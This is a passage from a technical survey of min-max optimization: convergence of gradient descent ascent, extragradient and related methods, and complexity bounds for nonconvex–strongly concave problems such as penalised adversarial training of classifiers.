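| Point | x | y | Average x so far | Average y so far | Duality gap of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
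| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0 | −1 | −0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 1 | −1 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ninth point is (1, 1) again. The players circle the edge of the square forever and never get closer to the equilibrium, where each flips a fair coin, but their averages do approach it. Each full lap adds zero to both running sums, so the error in each average is the current lap's contribution divided by the number of points so far.

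The last column measures how far a pair is from equilibrium. The duality gap is

gap(x, y) = max over y′ of f(x, y′) − min over x′ of f(x′, y).

The duality gap is the total that the two players could gain if each switched to a best response while the other's strategy stayed fixed. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly at a saddle point. For matching pennies it equals |x| + |y|. The points in the table all have a gap of 1 or 2, while the average of the first T points has a gap of at most 4/T.

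In any matrix game the gap is easy to compute, because each player always has a best response that is a single row or column. On an unbounded domain the gap can be useless. For example, if x and y can be any real numbers, the gap of xy is infinite everywhere except at the origin. *Last Iterate is Slower than Averaged Iterate* (Golowich, Pattathil and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the players deviate only within a ball around the solution, or uses the length of the gradient instead.

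### Why averaging works

Let z = (x, y) be any permitted pair, and let zₜ = (xₜ, yₜ) be the pairs that gradient descent ascent visits. A convex function lies above its tangents and a concave function lies below them, so

f(xₜ, yₜ) − f(x, yₜ) ≤ ∂f/∂x·(xₜ − x), f(xₜ, y) − f(xₜ, yₜ) ≤ ∂f/∂y·(y − yₜ),

with the slopes taken at zₜ. Adding the two gives

f(xₜ, y) − f(x, yₜ) ≤ F(zₜ)·(zₜ − z).

The right side is something the method controls. Expanding the squared distance to z after a step gives

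|zₜ₊₁ − z|² ≤ |zₜ − z|² − 2ηF(zₜ)·(zₜ − z) + η²|F(zₜ)|²,

where the inequality allows for projection, which never moves a pair further from a permitted one. Rearrange this for F(zₜ)·(zₜ − z) and average over T steps. The distances cancel in a chain, leaving only the first and the last. If D is the greatest distance from the starting pair to any permitted pair and G is the greatest length of F, then

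average of F(zₜ)·(zₜ − z) ≤ D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2.

This bound holds for any differentiable f, convex or not.

It remains to get from an average of payoffs to the payoff of an average. Write x̄ and ȳ for the averages of the xₜ and the yₜ. By Jensen's inequality, which extends the definition of convexity from two points to many,

f(x̄, y) − f(x, ȳ) ≤ average of [f(xₜ, y) − f(x, yₜ)].

Maximizing the left side over x and y gives the duality gap of (x̄, ȳ). With η = D/(G√T), this gap is at most DG/√T.

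The argument uses convexity and concavity twice, for the tangents and for Jensen's inequality, and neither step is valid without them. The function (x − y)² on the unit square shows how the Jensen step fails. Against x = ½, a maximising player who alternates between y = 0 and y = 1 gets ¼ every time, but the average choice, y = ½, gets 0. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) concludes that averaging has no tangible benefit beyond convex–concave problems, and that one has to study the iterates themselves.

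Boundedness also matters. If the players of xy can choose any real numbers and start at distance 1 from the origin, then with η = 0.1 the average of the first 1,000 points is about 1.45 from the origin, and this distance keeps growing as the spiral widens.

### The cost of a small gap

Since the gap is at most DG/√T, averaged gradient descent ascent is guaranteed to reach accuracy ε after (DG/ε)² queries. In matching pennies, starting from a corner, DG = 4, so the guarantee for ε = 0.01 is 160,000 queries. The table's averages did much better than this, but the guarantee has to cover every convex–concave function whose slopes are no steeper than G, including nonsmooth ones. Bubeck proves a more general version for saddle point mirror descent, which can use measures of distance other than the Euclidean one.

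With smoothness, extragradient can get rid of the term ηG²/2. Let wₜ = zₜ − ηF(zₜ) be the trial point, and suppose for simplicity that there are no constraints. Expanding the square as before, but with the slopes at wₜ, gives

|zₜ₊₁ − z|² = |zₜ − z|² − 2ηF(wₜ)·(wₜ − z) + η²|F(wₜ) − F(zₜ)|² − η²|F(zₜ)|².

The trial point is η|F(zₜ)| away from zₜ, so by smoothness the third term is at most η⁴L²|F(zₜ)|². When η is at most 1/L, the fourth term cancels it. The rest of the argument then applies to the average of the trial points, whose gap is at most LD²/(2T) when η = 1/L. The same bound holds with projections. For matching pennies with ε = 0.01, it gives 400 steps, or 800 queries.

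Korpelevich proved in 1976 that the iterates of extragradient converge, but not how fast. Nemirovski proved the rate of 1/T for the averages in 2004, in *Prox-Method with Rate of Convergence O(1/T) for Variational Inequalities*. His method, now known as mirror-prox, includes extragradient as a special case and can measure distance in a way that suits the players' permitted sets. For probability vectors, the natural choice is close to the KL divergence. The guaranteed gap for a game with p rows and q columns is then proportional to √(ln(p + 1)·ln(q + 1))/T times the table's largest entry in absolute value, so the number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grows slowly with the size of the game.

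Nemirovski tested this on random games whose payoff tables were mostly zeros. In the smallest, with 100 choices per player, the gap fell from 0.0018 after 512 steps to 0.00043 after 2,048. Four times the steps cut the gap to about a quarter, as the theory predicts. In the largest, with 20,000 choices per player, 2,048 steps took an hour on a 1.3 GHz Pentium and reduced the gap from 0.0018 to 0.000005, which is better than the guarantee. The program adjusted the step sizes as it ran, and in the largest game they averaged over 400, while the guarantee covered only about 0.125. Nemirovski cautions that random games may be unusually easy.

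Mokhtari and colleagues later showed that the 1/T rate holds without bounded sets, because the iterates of extragradient and of optimistic gradient descent ascent stay in a bounded region.

No first-order method can improve on the order 1/ε when there are many variables. Ouyang and Xu (2018), in *Lower complexity bounds of first-order methods for convex-concave bilinear saddle-point problems*, considered functions g(x) + y·(Ax − b) with g convex and smooth and with both players confined to balls. A query returns the gradient of g and the products of the matrix A with each player's vector. For every method and every t they construct a problem on which the gap after t steps is at least

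0.85·|A|·R_X·R_Y/(4t + 9),

where |A| is the strength of the coupling and R_X and R_Y are the radii. With all three equal to 1, a gap of 0.01 takes at least 20 steps. Extragradient started from the centre is sure to get there in 100. The constants differ, but both counts grow like 1/ε.

The full bound has a second term, which depends on the smoothness of g and shrinks like 1/t². This is the rate for plain convex minimisation, where momentum reduces the number of iterations to order 1/√ε. The coupling between the players rules out this rate unless the problem has more curvature. If g is strongly convex with constant μ, the lower bound becomes proportional to |A|²R_Y²/(μt²), and some methods match it. The number of iterations needed to reach a gap of ε therefore falls from order 1/ε to 1/√ε when one player's objective has this curvature, and to log(1/ε) when both do.

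The lower bound needs at least 4t + 9 variables per player. With few variables, a cutting-plane method can do far better. It maintains a region that contains the solution z* and queries a point z near the region's centre. Monotonicity implies F(z)·(z − z*) ≥ 0, so the method can cut the region with a plane through z and discard the side that cannot contain z*. A cut through the centre of gravity always removes at least 37 per cent of the volume. With d variables in total, each extra digit of accuracy in every direction requires a volume 10^d times smaller, which takes about 5d queries. Bernasconi and colleagues describe the number of queries as polynomial in d and log(1/ε). Ten variables need only about 50 queries per digit, but a million variables need about five million, and finding each centre takes further work.

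### The last iterate

Averaging the weights of neural networks is not guaranteed to give a sensible result, because their objectives are not convex–concave, and storing the average can take a lot of memory. Researchers therefore also want to know how good the latest pair is.

For extragradient with constant steps, it is worse than the average. To see why, let the strength of the coupling vary:

f(x, y) = axy, with a anywhere between 0 and L.

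Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 1 − η²a² + η⁴a⁴. The distance falls exponentially on any one of these functions, but very slowly when a is small. The gradient at distance r has length a·r, so slow convergence matters little when a is very small, because the gradient is small from the start. The gradient after T steps is largest at an intermediate value, a ≈ 1/(η√T), where it is still about 0.6/(η√T) times the starting distance. With η = 0.5, T = 10,000 and a starting distance of 1, this value is a = 0.02, and the gradient has only fallen from 0.02 to 0.012.

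The average doesn't have this weakness. The pairs circle the origin and largely cancel, so the length of their sum is at most 2/(ηa) times the starting distance. Dividing by T and multiplying by a shows that the average's gradient is at most 2/(ηT) times the starting distance, a bound that doesn't depend on the coupling strength a. In the same example, the average's gradient is at most 0.0004.

Golowich and colleagues proved that the last iterate of extragradient has an error of order 1/√T on general convex–concave problems, and that no method that repeats the same linear update at every step can improve on that order for its last iterate. Their upper bound needed an extra assumption on the second derivatives of f, but later proofs removed this assumption.

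Methods that change their update over time are not subject to the limit. In anchoring, for example, each step includes a slight pull back towards the starting point, and this pull weakens over time. Combined with extragradient, anchoring gives the last iterate an error of order 1/T, the best possible.

Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes*, asked whether varying the step size alone would be enough. A long step helps weakly coupled pairs. When ηa = 1/√2, for example, one step cuts the squared distance by a quarter. The same step pushes strongly coupled pairs outwards, because a step increases the distance when ηa exceeds 1. Their schedule therefore mixes many short steps with a few long ones, and the frequency of the long steps falls as a power of their length. If the trial step and the real step have the same length, the error falls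 almost as fast as T^(−2/3), and no schedule can have a better exponent. If the two lengths may differ, the error falls almost as fast as 1/T. These results cover functions that are linear in each variable, and the general convex–concave case is open.

The table lists the complexity of solving smooth convex–concave problems. The gap and the gradient are different measures, so rows that use one aren't directly comparable with rows that use the other.

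| Method | Point returned | What must be at most ε | Order of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent ascent, positive steps | average | duality gap | 1/ε² |
| Extragradient; mirror-prox | average | duality gap | 1/ε |
| Extragradient, constant steps | last | length of the gradient | 1/ε² |
| Extragradient with anchoring | last | length of the gradient | 1/ε |
| Cutting planes | a point in the final region | duality gap | polynomial in d and log(1/ε) |

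### Negative step sizes

Shugart and Altschuler showed in 2025 that the last iterate of plain gradient descent ascent converges on xy if some of the step sizes are negative. The usual account, that gradient descent ascent cannot solve xy without a trial step, a memory of past gradients or averaging, is therefore wrong as stated.

Let α be the minimising player's step size and β the maximising player's. One step is then

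x_new = x − αy, y_new = y + βx.

This map multiplies the area of any region by 1 + αβ. If neither step size is ever negative, areas never shrink, so the method cannot bring a whole disc of starting points to the origin. The same holds if the players always use the same step size, since 1 + α² is at least 1. Constant step sizes also fail, whatever their signs. A schedule that works must therefore vary over time, give the players different step sizes and sometimes use negative ones.

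The simplest such schedule repeats a pair of steps. In the first, α = h and β = −h, so the minimising player moves down its slope as usual while the maximising player moves the wrong way. In the second, the signs swap. Written as matrices, with a semicolon between rows and the first step on the right, the two steps together are

[1, h; h, 1] × [1, −h; −h, 1] = [1 − h², 0; 0, 1 − h²].

Over two steps, the sideways movements cancel and both coordinates are multiplied by 1 − h². For example, with h = 0.1, the first step moves the point from (1, −1) to (1.1, −1.1), and the second moves it to (0.99, −0.99). The second change is larger because it is 10 per cent of 1.1 rather than of 1. After 1,000 steps, the distance to the solution is 0.66 per cent of its initial value. Extragradient reaches 0.7 per cent in the same number of steps but needs twice as many queries. With h = 1, the method reaches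 the solution exactly in two steps.

Equivalently, each pair of steps is one step of gradient descent on ½|∇f|², which for xy is ½(x² + y²). Both players are in effect minimising the same function, so they don't go in circles. When a problem mixes strong and weak couplings, h can therefore follow a classical schedule for minimising quadratic functions, which David Young published in 1953. The number of steps is then proportional to the ratio between the strongest and the weakest coupling, whereas the standard guarantees for extragradient grow with the square of that ratio. For any convex–concave quadratic function, a related schedule reduces the gradient after T steps, for even T, to L/(T + 1) times the starting distance. No first-order method has a better guarantee, even by a constant factor.

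Functions that are not quadratic need a different schedule. Suppose f depends only on x and equals ½x² between −1 and 1 and |x| − ½ elsewhere. On either side of that interval the slope is constant, so equal steps forward and backward cancel and x makes no progress. Shugart and Altschuler therefore leave out one of the two backward moves. In each pair of steps, a coin toss decides which player steps backward and then forward, while the other steps forward once and then waits. On average, both players now also make some ordinary progress. With h = 2/(9L), the expected squared gradient, averaged over T pairs of steps, is at most about 122·L²D²/T, where D is the starting distance from the solution. Reaching a gradient of length ε therefore takes order 1/ε² queries, which matches extragradient's last iterate but is slower than anchoring. The guarantee is for the best point (x, y) visited, and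 whether it extends to the last one is open.

The usual account is right only that gradient descent ascent fails on xy with the step sizes people normally use. The gradients contain enough information for it to converge. The trick that makes it converge depends on knowing which variables belong to which player, and this information is lost in the classical theory of monotone problems, which treats z = (x, y) as a single vector. A follow-up, *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (2025), shows that methods that treat the players differently can converge strictly faster than any first-order method that treats them alike, including those with momentum or trial steps.

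## Nonconvex–strongly concave problems: training against penalised perturbations

When x holds the weights of a neural network, f is not convex in x and a saddle point may not exist. Proofs can then no longer use the distance to a saddle point to measure progress, and averaging the iterates no longer makes sense. However, if f is strongly concave in y, the value function Φ is smooth, and a method can make progress by decreasing Φ. This is why strong concavity in y is the usual assumption when f is not convex in x.

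### An adversary who pays for changes

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, train a classifier against an adversary who may alter the training data but pays a penalty for doing so. For one training example a, the game is

f(x, y) = ℓ(x, y) − (γ/2)|y − a|²,

where x holds the classifier's weights, y is the altered example, ℓ is the classifier's loss and γ is the weight of the penalty. With many examples, f is an average of such terms, and the adversary solves a separate problem for each example.

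The loss of a neural network is usually not concave in y, so the penalty has to supply the concavity. Suppose the second derivative of ℓ in y is at most 5 in every direction, and γ = 6. The penalty contributes −6, so the second derivative of f in y is at most 5 − 6 = −1. Thus f is strongly concave in y with μ = 1 for any such ℓ.

The loss 5(1 − cos y), where the input y is a single number, has second derivative 5 cos y, which lies between −5 and 5. If the original input is a = 1 and γ = 6, the adversary's best response is y = 1.81, which raises the loss from 2.3 to 6.2 and incurs a penalty of 2.0. With γ = 60, the best response is y = 1.07, and the loss rises only to 2.6.

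If we move the original input to a = 0 and lower γ to 4, which is less than the loss's curvature there, the adversary has two best responses, y = 1.13 and y = −1.13. The original input is then a local minimum of f in y, where the slope is zero, so an adversary that starts there and follows the slope never moves.

A penalty heavy enough for strong concavity therefore limits the attacks that the classifier trains against. At the best response the slope of f in y is zero, so γ(y − a) equals the slope of the loss. If that slope is never steeper than S, the adversary never moves an example by more than S/γ. Since γ has to exceed 5 in the example, no attack can be larger than S/5. Allowing attacks close to that limit makes κ large. At γ = 6 the second derivative of f in y lies between −11 and −1, so κ is at least 11. At γ = 5.1 it lies between −10.1 and −0.1, so κ is at least 101, although the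 limit on the attack is only 18 per cent higher.

The penalised problem also gives a guarantee against an adversary with a fixed budget. Suppose the adversary may choose any changes for which the average of ½|y − a|² over the training examples is at most ρ. Adding back the penalty shows that

average loss ≤ average of f + γρ ≤ Φ(x) + γρ.

Sinha and colleagues call this bound a certificate, and prove a version for new data that includes a statistical error term. On the training data, the bound is exact when ρ equals the amount by which the penalised adversary perturbs the data. The argument holds for any γ, but strong concavity makes Φ(x) easy to compute.

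They tested the method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. With the penalty they chose, f was strongly concave for 98 per cent of the training images, so the theory covered almost all of them. The method did at least as well as other kinds of adversarial training when the changes to the images were imperceptible, but worse when they were large. Large changes require a small γ, and the authors concede that their method is then a heuristic like the others. Training took five to ten times as long as ordinary training.

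The loss also has to be smooth in y. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, s) and has a kink at zero. No finite γ can cancel the curvature of an upward kink. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation for such networks is NP-hard, so they replace the ReLU with a smooth unit. The certificate also holds against attacks with a hard limit on each change, because limiting every change also limits the average. The convergence guarantee does not cover training directly against such attacks, which is the more common form of adversarial training, because f is generally not concave in y when there is no penalty inside the limit.

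### From curvature in y to a smooth value function

Strong concavity in y has five consequences, each of which uses the one before. None of them needs convexity in x.

1. The best response is unique. If two different choices of y both attained the maximum, strong concavity would make f higher at their midpoint, which is impossible.

2. The best response moves at most κ times as fast as x. Suppose first that y is unconstrained, so that the slope in y is zero at y*(x). When x moves to x′, smoothness allows the slope at the old best response to become at most L|x′ − x|. Strong concavity makes the slope at distance d from the new best response at least μd. Therefore μ|y*(x′) − y*(x)| ≤ L|x′ − x|. With constraints, the game-stationary conditions for y lead to the same bound.

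3. The gradient of Φ is the x-gradient of f at the best response: ∇Φ(x) = ∂f/∂x(x, y*(x)). This is Danskin's theorem, from a 1967 book by John Danskin on max-min theory and the allocation of weapons. To see why it holds, compare Φ at two nearby points. Keeping the old best response y*(x) can only do worse at x′ than y*(x′), and the reverse holds at x, so

   f(x′, y*(x)) − f(x, y*(x)) ≤ Φ(x′) − Φ(x) ≤ f(x′, y*(x′)) − f(x, y*(x′)).

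Both ends are changes in f with y held fixed. As x′ approaches x, the new best response approaches the old one, and both ends have the same slope.

4. Φ is smooth with constant at most L(1 + κ). Between x and x′, the gradient in Danskin's formula changes because x moves and because the best response moves. The first effect is at most L|x′ − x| and the second at most Lκ|x′ − x|.

5. Minimising Φ is ordinary smooth nonconvex minimisation. Gradient steps of size 1/(L(1 + κ)) on Φ reach a gradient no longer than ε in at most 2L(1 + κ)Δ/ε² steps, where Δ is how far Φ starts above its lowest value.

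The formula in the third step has no term for the change in the best response, even though changing x changes it. At the best response, f is flat in y or falls in every direction the constraints allow, so a small shift in the best response has no first-order effect on the maximum. The minimising player can therefore compute the gradient of Φ without knowing how the adversary will react to the next move.

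These steps are easy to check on

f(x, y) = xy − (μ/2)y², with y unconstrained.

The slope of f in y is x − μy, so the best response is y*(x) = x/μ, and substituting it gives Φ(x) = x²/(2μ). The slope of Φ is x/μ. The slope of f in x is y, which also equals x/μ at the best response, as Danskin's theorem requires. For μ = 0.1, L is about 1.05 and κ about 10.5. The best response moves 10 times as fast as x, compared with a general bound of 10.5, and the second derivative of Φ is 10, compared with a bound of about 12.1. Both bounds are therefore close to the true values even in this small example. As μ approaches 0, the parabola narrows and Φ loses smoothness in the limit.

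Without strong concavity, the argument fails at its first step. In the cake problem, every y is a best response to an even cut, but a tiny change in the cut makes the best response jump to one end of its range. The two bounds in the inequality from Danskin's theorem then have different limits from the left and the right, so Φ has a kink at the even cut.

Since Φ now has a gradient everywhere, the natural aim is a point x with |∇Φ(x)| ≤ ε. Small slopes of f give a weaker guarantee. If both slopes of f are at most ε in length at a pair (x, y), and y is unconstrained, then y may be as far as ε/μ from the best response, and |∇Φ(x)| may be as large as (1 + κ)ε. In the example with μ = 0.01, the slopes of f at x = 0.01 and y = 0 are 0 and 0.01, but the slope of Φ is 1. Conversely, given an x that is nearly stationary for Φ, Lin and colleagues use on the order of κ·log(1/ε) more queries to find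 a y that makes the pair nearly game-stationary.

### Tracking a moving best response

The obvious algorithm has two loops. The inner loop runs gradient ascent on y until y is close to the best response, and the outer loop takes one step in x. Sinha and colleagues train this way in their experiments, with 15 ascent steps for each step in x. At γ = 6 in the example above, each ascent step of size 1/6 multiplies the distance to the best response by at most 5/6, so 15 steps leave at most 6.5 per cent of the initial distance. For general problems, ignoring logarithmic factors, plain gradient ascent takes order κ steps per inner loop and the outer loop takes order κ/ε² steps, so the total is of order κ²/ε².

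Gradient descent ascent takes one step in y for each step in x. The current y may not be near the best response, so the x-gradient it uses may differ from ∇Φ. Lin, Jin and Jordan proved in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (2019) that the method still finds a nearly stationary point of Φ with order κ²/ε² queries if x moves slowly enough. People who trained generative adversarial networks already used different step sizes for the two players, but the existing theory only described behaviour near a solution and in the limit.

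The best response for y changes as x changes, and a rough calculation shows how slowly it has to change for y to keep up. Let α be the step size for x, 1/L the step size for y, and g the length of the x-gradient that the method uses.

In one ascent step, y closes at least a fraction 1/(2κ) of its distance to the current best response. Meanwhile x moves by αg, and the best response moves by at most κ times as much. If y lags behind by a distance d, the lag stops growing once the part closed in each step equals the part added:

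d/(2κ) = καg, so d = 2κ²αg.

A lag of d changes the x-gradient by at most Ld = 2κ²Lαg. To keep this bound to at most g/2, α must be at most 1/(4κ²L). One factor of κ comes from how fast the best response moves as x changes, and the other from how slowly y catches up.

The actual proof cannot assume that the lag settles down. Lin and colleagues, in their simplified proof of 2025, follow the squared lag δₜ = |y*(xₜ) − yₜ|² and show that

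δₜ ≤ (1 − 1/(2κ) + 4κ³L²α²)·δₜ₋₁ + 4κ³α²|∇Φ(xₜ₋₁)|².

The lag shrinks by itself if 4κ³L²α² is smaller than 1/(2κ), which again requires α to be of order 1/(κ²L). They take α = 1/(16(κ + 1)²L). For L = 1 and κ = 100, this is 1/163,216, while the step size for y is 1.

The rest of the proof treats the method as gradient descent on Φ with errors. Each x-step lowers Φ by an amount of order α|∇Φ|², up to an error of order αL²δₜ. Adding up the inequality for the lag bounds the total error by a fraction of the total progress, plus a contribution from the initial lag. Since Φ can fall by at most Δ in all, the gradients cannot stay long. The number of queries is of order

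(κ²LΔ + κL²D²)/ε²,

where D is the diameter of the set Y.

The theorem guarantees that at least one x the method visits is nearly stationary, but not that the last one is. The maximising player's choice can still be changing when x is nearly stationary.

Lin and colleagues compared the two kinds of method on a robust form of logistic regression, in which y reweights the training examples and a penalty on uneven weights makes f strongly concave. Gradient descent ascent with two step sizes converged faster than a two-loop method on all six datasets. They chose the ratio between the step sizes by trying 10, 100 and 1,000 instead of taking it from the theorem. The experiment therefore supports moving x more slowly than y, but gives little evidence about the factor κ².

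### How much slower x has to move

Near a solution, a step-size ratio of order κ is enough for gradient descent ascent to converge. Li, Farnia and colleagues (2022), in *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent*, studied points where Φ has a local minimum with positive curvature and f curves downwards in y. They proved that the method converges from nearby if the step size for y is at least 2κ times the step size for x, with κ measured at the solution, and both step sizes are chosen suitably.

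They also proved that a ratio of κ or less can fail, using the function

f(x, y) = −(μ/2)y² + Lxy − (L/2)x².

For fixed y, this is concave in x, so the curvature in x pushes the minimising player away from the solution. The maximising player's best response is y = κx, which gives Φ(x) = (L/2)(κ − 1)x². When κ > 1, Φ has its minimum at zero, so the minimising player benefits from approaching zero, but only because the maximising player responds to x.

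Let α and β be the step sizes for x and y. One step of gradient descent ascent multiplies the area of any region by

1 + αL − βμ + αβL(L − μ).

If β/α is at most κ, then βμ is at most αL and the factor is above 1. Areas therefore grow, and the method cannot converge from every starting point, however small the steps are, just as on xy with positive steps. For L = 1, μ = 0.1 and β = 0.25, the threshold for β/α is 10. In the long run, the distance grows by about 1.8 per cent per step at a ratio of 5 and shrinks by about 0.5 per cent per step at a ratio of 20.

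An unnecessarily large ratio slows convergence, because β cannot be much above 1/L, so x must take tiny steps. For example, the minimising player might have a second variable with a curvature of 0.1 and no coupling to y. With β = 0.25, reducing that variable's error a thousandfold takes about 5,500 steps at a ratio of 20 and about 27,600 at a ratio of κ² = 100.

The lower limit on the ratio applies to the whole class, since the hard function is nonconvex–strongly concave everywhere. The guarantee for a ratio of order κ is global only for quadratic functions. For other functions it holds only near a solution, and the general proof still uses κ². In practice people often train generative adversarial networks with nearly equal step sizes, and Li, Farnia and colleagues did so successfully on two sets of small images. The theory does not explain this success, because training such networks is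 not a strongly concave problem and need not resemble the worst function in the class.

### The best possible cost

Gradient descent on Φ is slow because Φ can be κ times less smooth than f. A better method adds a term that makes f convex in x. Choose a centre c, usually the current x, and solve the game

f(x, y) + L|x − c|².

Because f is L-smooth, its second derivative in x is at least −L, and the extra term adds 2L. The new game is therefore strongly convex in x with constant L and still strongly concave in y with constant μ. Its smoothness constant is at most 3L, so the condition numbers are at most 3 for x and 3κ for y. An accelerated method for strongly convex–strongly concave problems solves it in order √κ queries, up to logarithmic factors.

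Let u be the minimising player's choice in the solution of this game. The gradient of Φ(x) + L|x − c|² is zero there, so ∇Φ(u) = 2L(c − u). Since u does at least as well as c in the new game,

Φ(u) ≤ Φ(c) − L|u − c|² = Φ(c) − |∇Φ(u)|²/(4L).

Each round lowers Φ by more than ε²/(4L) until the gradient norm is at most ε. The number of rounds is therefore at most of order LΔ/ε², independent of κ. Each round takes about √κ gradient evaluations, so the total is of order √κ·LΔ/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

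*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Minimax Optimization* reached this order in 2020, up to a factor of log²(1/ε). *The Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2021) removed that factor by solving the rounds with extragradient inside a general acceleration scheme. It also proved a lower bound of order √κ·LΔ/ε². Li and colleagues published the same lower bound a few weeks later, using a different construction.

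In the hard functions of Li and colleagues, the coordinates form a chain. A method that starts at zero can reach at most one new coordinate per query, and the norm of ∇Φ stays above ε until the method has reached almost the whole chain. For plain nonconvex minimisation, the chain has on the order of LΔ/ε² links. In the minimax version, information must pass through about √κ coordinates of y to get from one x-coordinate to the next, which multiplies the number of queries by √κ. Much longer paths would not help the proof, because the curvature in y weakens the signal exponentially over distances longer than about √κ.

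The table takes L = Δ = 1 and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| | Order of queries | With κ = 100 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent ascent with two step sizes | κ²/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Smoothed gradient descent ascent | κ/ε² | 1,000,000 |
| Accelerated method applied to a series of games | √κ/ε² | 100,000 |
| Lower bound | √κ/ε² | 100,000 |
| Lower bound for plain nonconvex minimisation | 1/ε² | 10,000 |

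The smoothed method in the second row adds a slowly moving quadratic term in x and still needs only one loop. It also works under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which is weaker than strong concavity. At κ = 100, the best method for problems with a strongly concave inner maximisation needs only about ten times as much computation in the worst case as plain minimisation.

### Noisy gradients

Training on large datasets uses gradients from random samples of the data. Suppose each query returns a random vector whose average is the true gradient and whose variance is at most σ². Lin, Jin and Jordan showed in 2019 that order κ³/ε⁴ noisy queries suffice for gradient descent ascent. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound of order κ^(1/3)/ε⁴. At κ = 1,000 the two bounds differed by a factor of a hundred million. In 2022, a method called SAPD+ reduced the upper bound to order κ/ε⁴.

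Zhou (2026), in *Tight Stochastic Condition-Number Dependence in Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, proved that the factor κ is necessary for zero-respecting methods. The proof again uses a chain of order LΔ/ε² links, but each link is now visible only through a y-gradient of size about ε/√κ. Most queries return zero for this component. With a small probability p, the query returns the component divided by p, which keeps the average correct. The variance is about ε²/(κp), so p can be as small as ε²/(κσ²). A method waits about κσ²/ε² queries for each link, and multiplying by the number of links gives

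κLΔσ²/ε⁴.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Fresh-Gradient Complexity of Nonconvex–Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, extended this bound to every randomised method and found a matching upper bound, apart from logarithms. An AI research system at Peking University carried out nearly all of the work. The total is of order

√κLΔ/ε² + κLΔσ²/ε⁴ + κ²σ²/ε² + √κ·log(G/(ε√κ)),

where G bounds the length of the y-gradient at the starting point, and the last term counts as zero when the logarithm is negative.

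The first term is the number of queries needed without noise, and the second is the number needed to find the chain through noise. The term κ²σ²/ε² comes from a different difficulty, which arises even when Φ can decrease little further. Wu and colleagues construct two functions, each with one x-variable and one y-variable, such that no x is nearly stationary for both. Their gradients differ by at most order ε/κ at every point, so telling them apart through noise of size σ takes order (κσ/ε)² queries. With L = Δ = σ = 1, κ = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this term is about 100 million and the second term is about 10 million, so a bound that gives only the highest power of 1/ε would omit the larger term.

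### The starting error in y

A bound on Δ limits how far Φ can fall, but not how far the first y is from the best response. In the theorem for gradient descent ascent, this uncertainty enters through κL²D²/ε². Wu and colleagues show that for the best methods it enters only through its logarithm. Multiplying G by 1,000 adds about 7√κ to the last term of their formula and does not change the terms with noise.

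Yet some bound on the starting error is necessary. If G can be arbitrarily large, no finite number of queries suffices for problems of every dimension, even with exact gradients. The proof uses a long path of y-coordinates with a strong push at the far end. The push's effect weakens exponentially along the path, but a large enough push still affects x at the near end. A hidden sign in the middle of the path determines which values of x are nearly stationary. For any number of queries, one can make the path too long for a method to find the sign in time, and then make the push strong enough for the sign to matter. Each of these problems has a fixed dimension, however, and may still be solvable with finitely many queries.

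### Averages over many examples

In robust training, f is an average over n examples, and a method can query the gradient for one example at a time. The natural measure of work is therefore the number of single-example gradients. Processing all examples in every step multiplies the best rate by n, to n√κ/ε².

*The Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* reduced this in 2021 to order (n + n^(3/4)√κ)/ε², while its lower bound, for large κ, was of order n + √(nκ)/ε². Zhou (2026), in *Near-Optimal Complexity of Finite-Sum Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization*, closed the gap. Leaving out L, Δ and logarithms, the cost is

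n + min(√n·κ, n^(3/4)·√κ)/ε².

With n = 10,000 and κ = 10, the factor in front of 1/ε² is 1,000, compared with about 32,000 for a method that processes every example in each step. With κ = 10,000, the two factors are 100,000 and 1,000,000.

For small κ, Zhou's method keeps a running estimate of the full gradient and updates it from a few examples at a time, even when it moves to a new game with a new centre. The lower-bound construction places each link in y in a randomly chosen example, so a method has to search through order n examples to find the next link. The result assumes that y starts exactly at the best response and that the examples' gradients are smooth on average, in mean square. If every example has to be smooth with the same constant, part of the gap remains open.

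### When the problem has no curvature of its own

A common objection to these results is that many applications have no natural strong concavity. When the largest of several losses is written as a maximum over weights y, the objective is linear in y, as it is in matrix games. In these problems μ is zero, κ is infinite and none of the rates applies.

The usual remedy when a function is concave but not strongly concave in y is to subtract (μ/2)|y − y₀|², which makes it strongly concave. If every permitted y is within D of y₀, this lowers Φ by at most μD²/2. With D = 1 and μ = 0.01, the error in Φ is at most 0.005, and κ is about 100 when L = 1. A smaller error requires a smaller μ and hence a larger κ, which in the best known guarantees raises the amount of computation from order 1/ε² to order 1/ε³.

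Curvature of this kind is often weak. *The Complexity of Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* notes that κ is commonly inversely proportional to the penalty's weight, and that the best penalty for learning from n examples makes κ grow at least as fast as √n. With a million examples, κ is then of order 1,000 or more. Lin and colleagues give a small example with a generative adversarial network whose discriminator, the network that separates real samples from fake ones, is linear in its two parameters, so they subtract 0.001·|y|², which makes μ = 0.002. The coupling alone makes L at least 1, so κ is at least 500, and the step sizes in their theorem would have a ratio of at least four million. They tried ratios up to 1,000. Within that range, gradient descent ascent beat two popular adaptive methods when the generator was linear, but lost to both when the generator was a small neural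 network.

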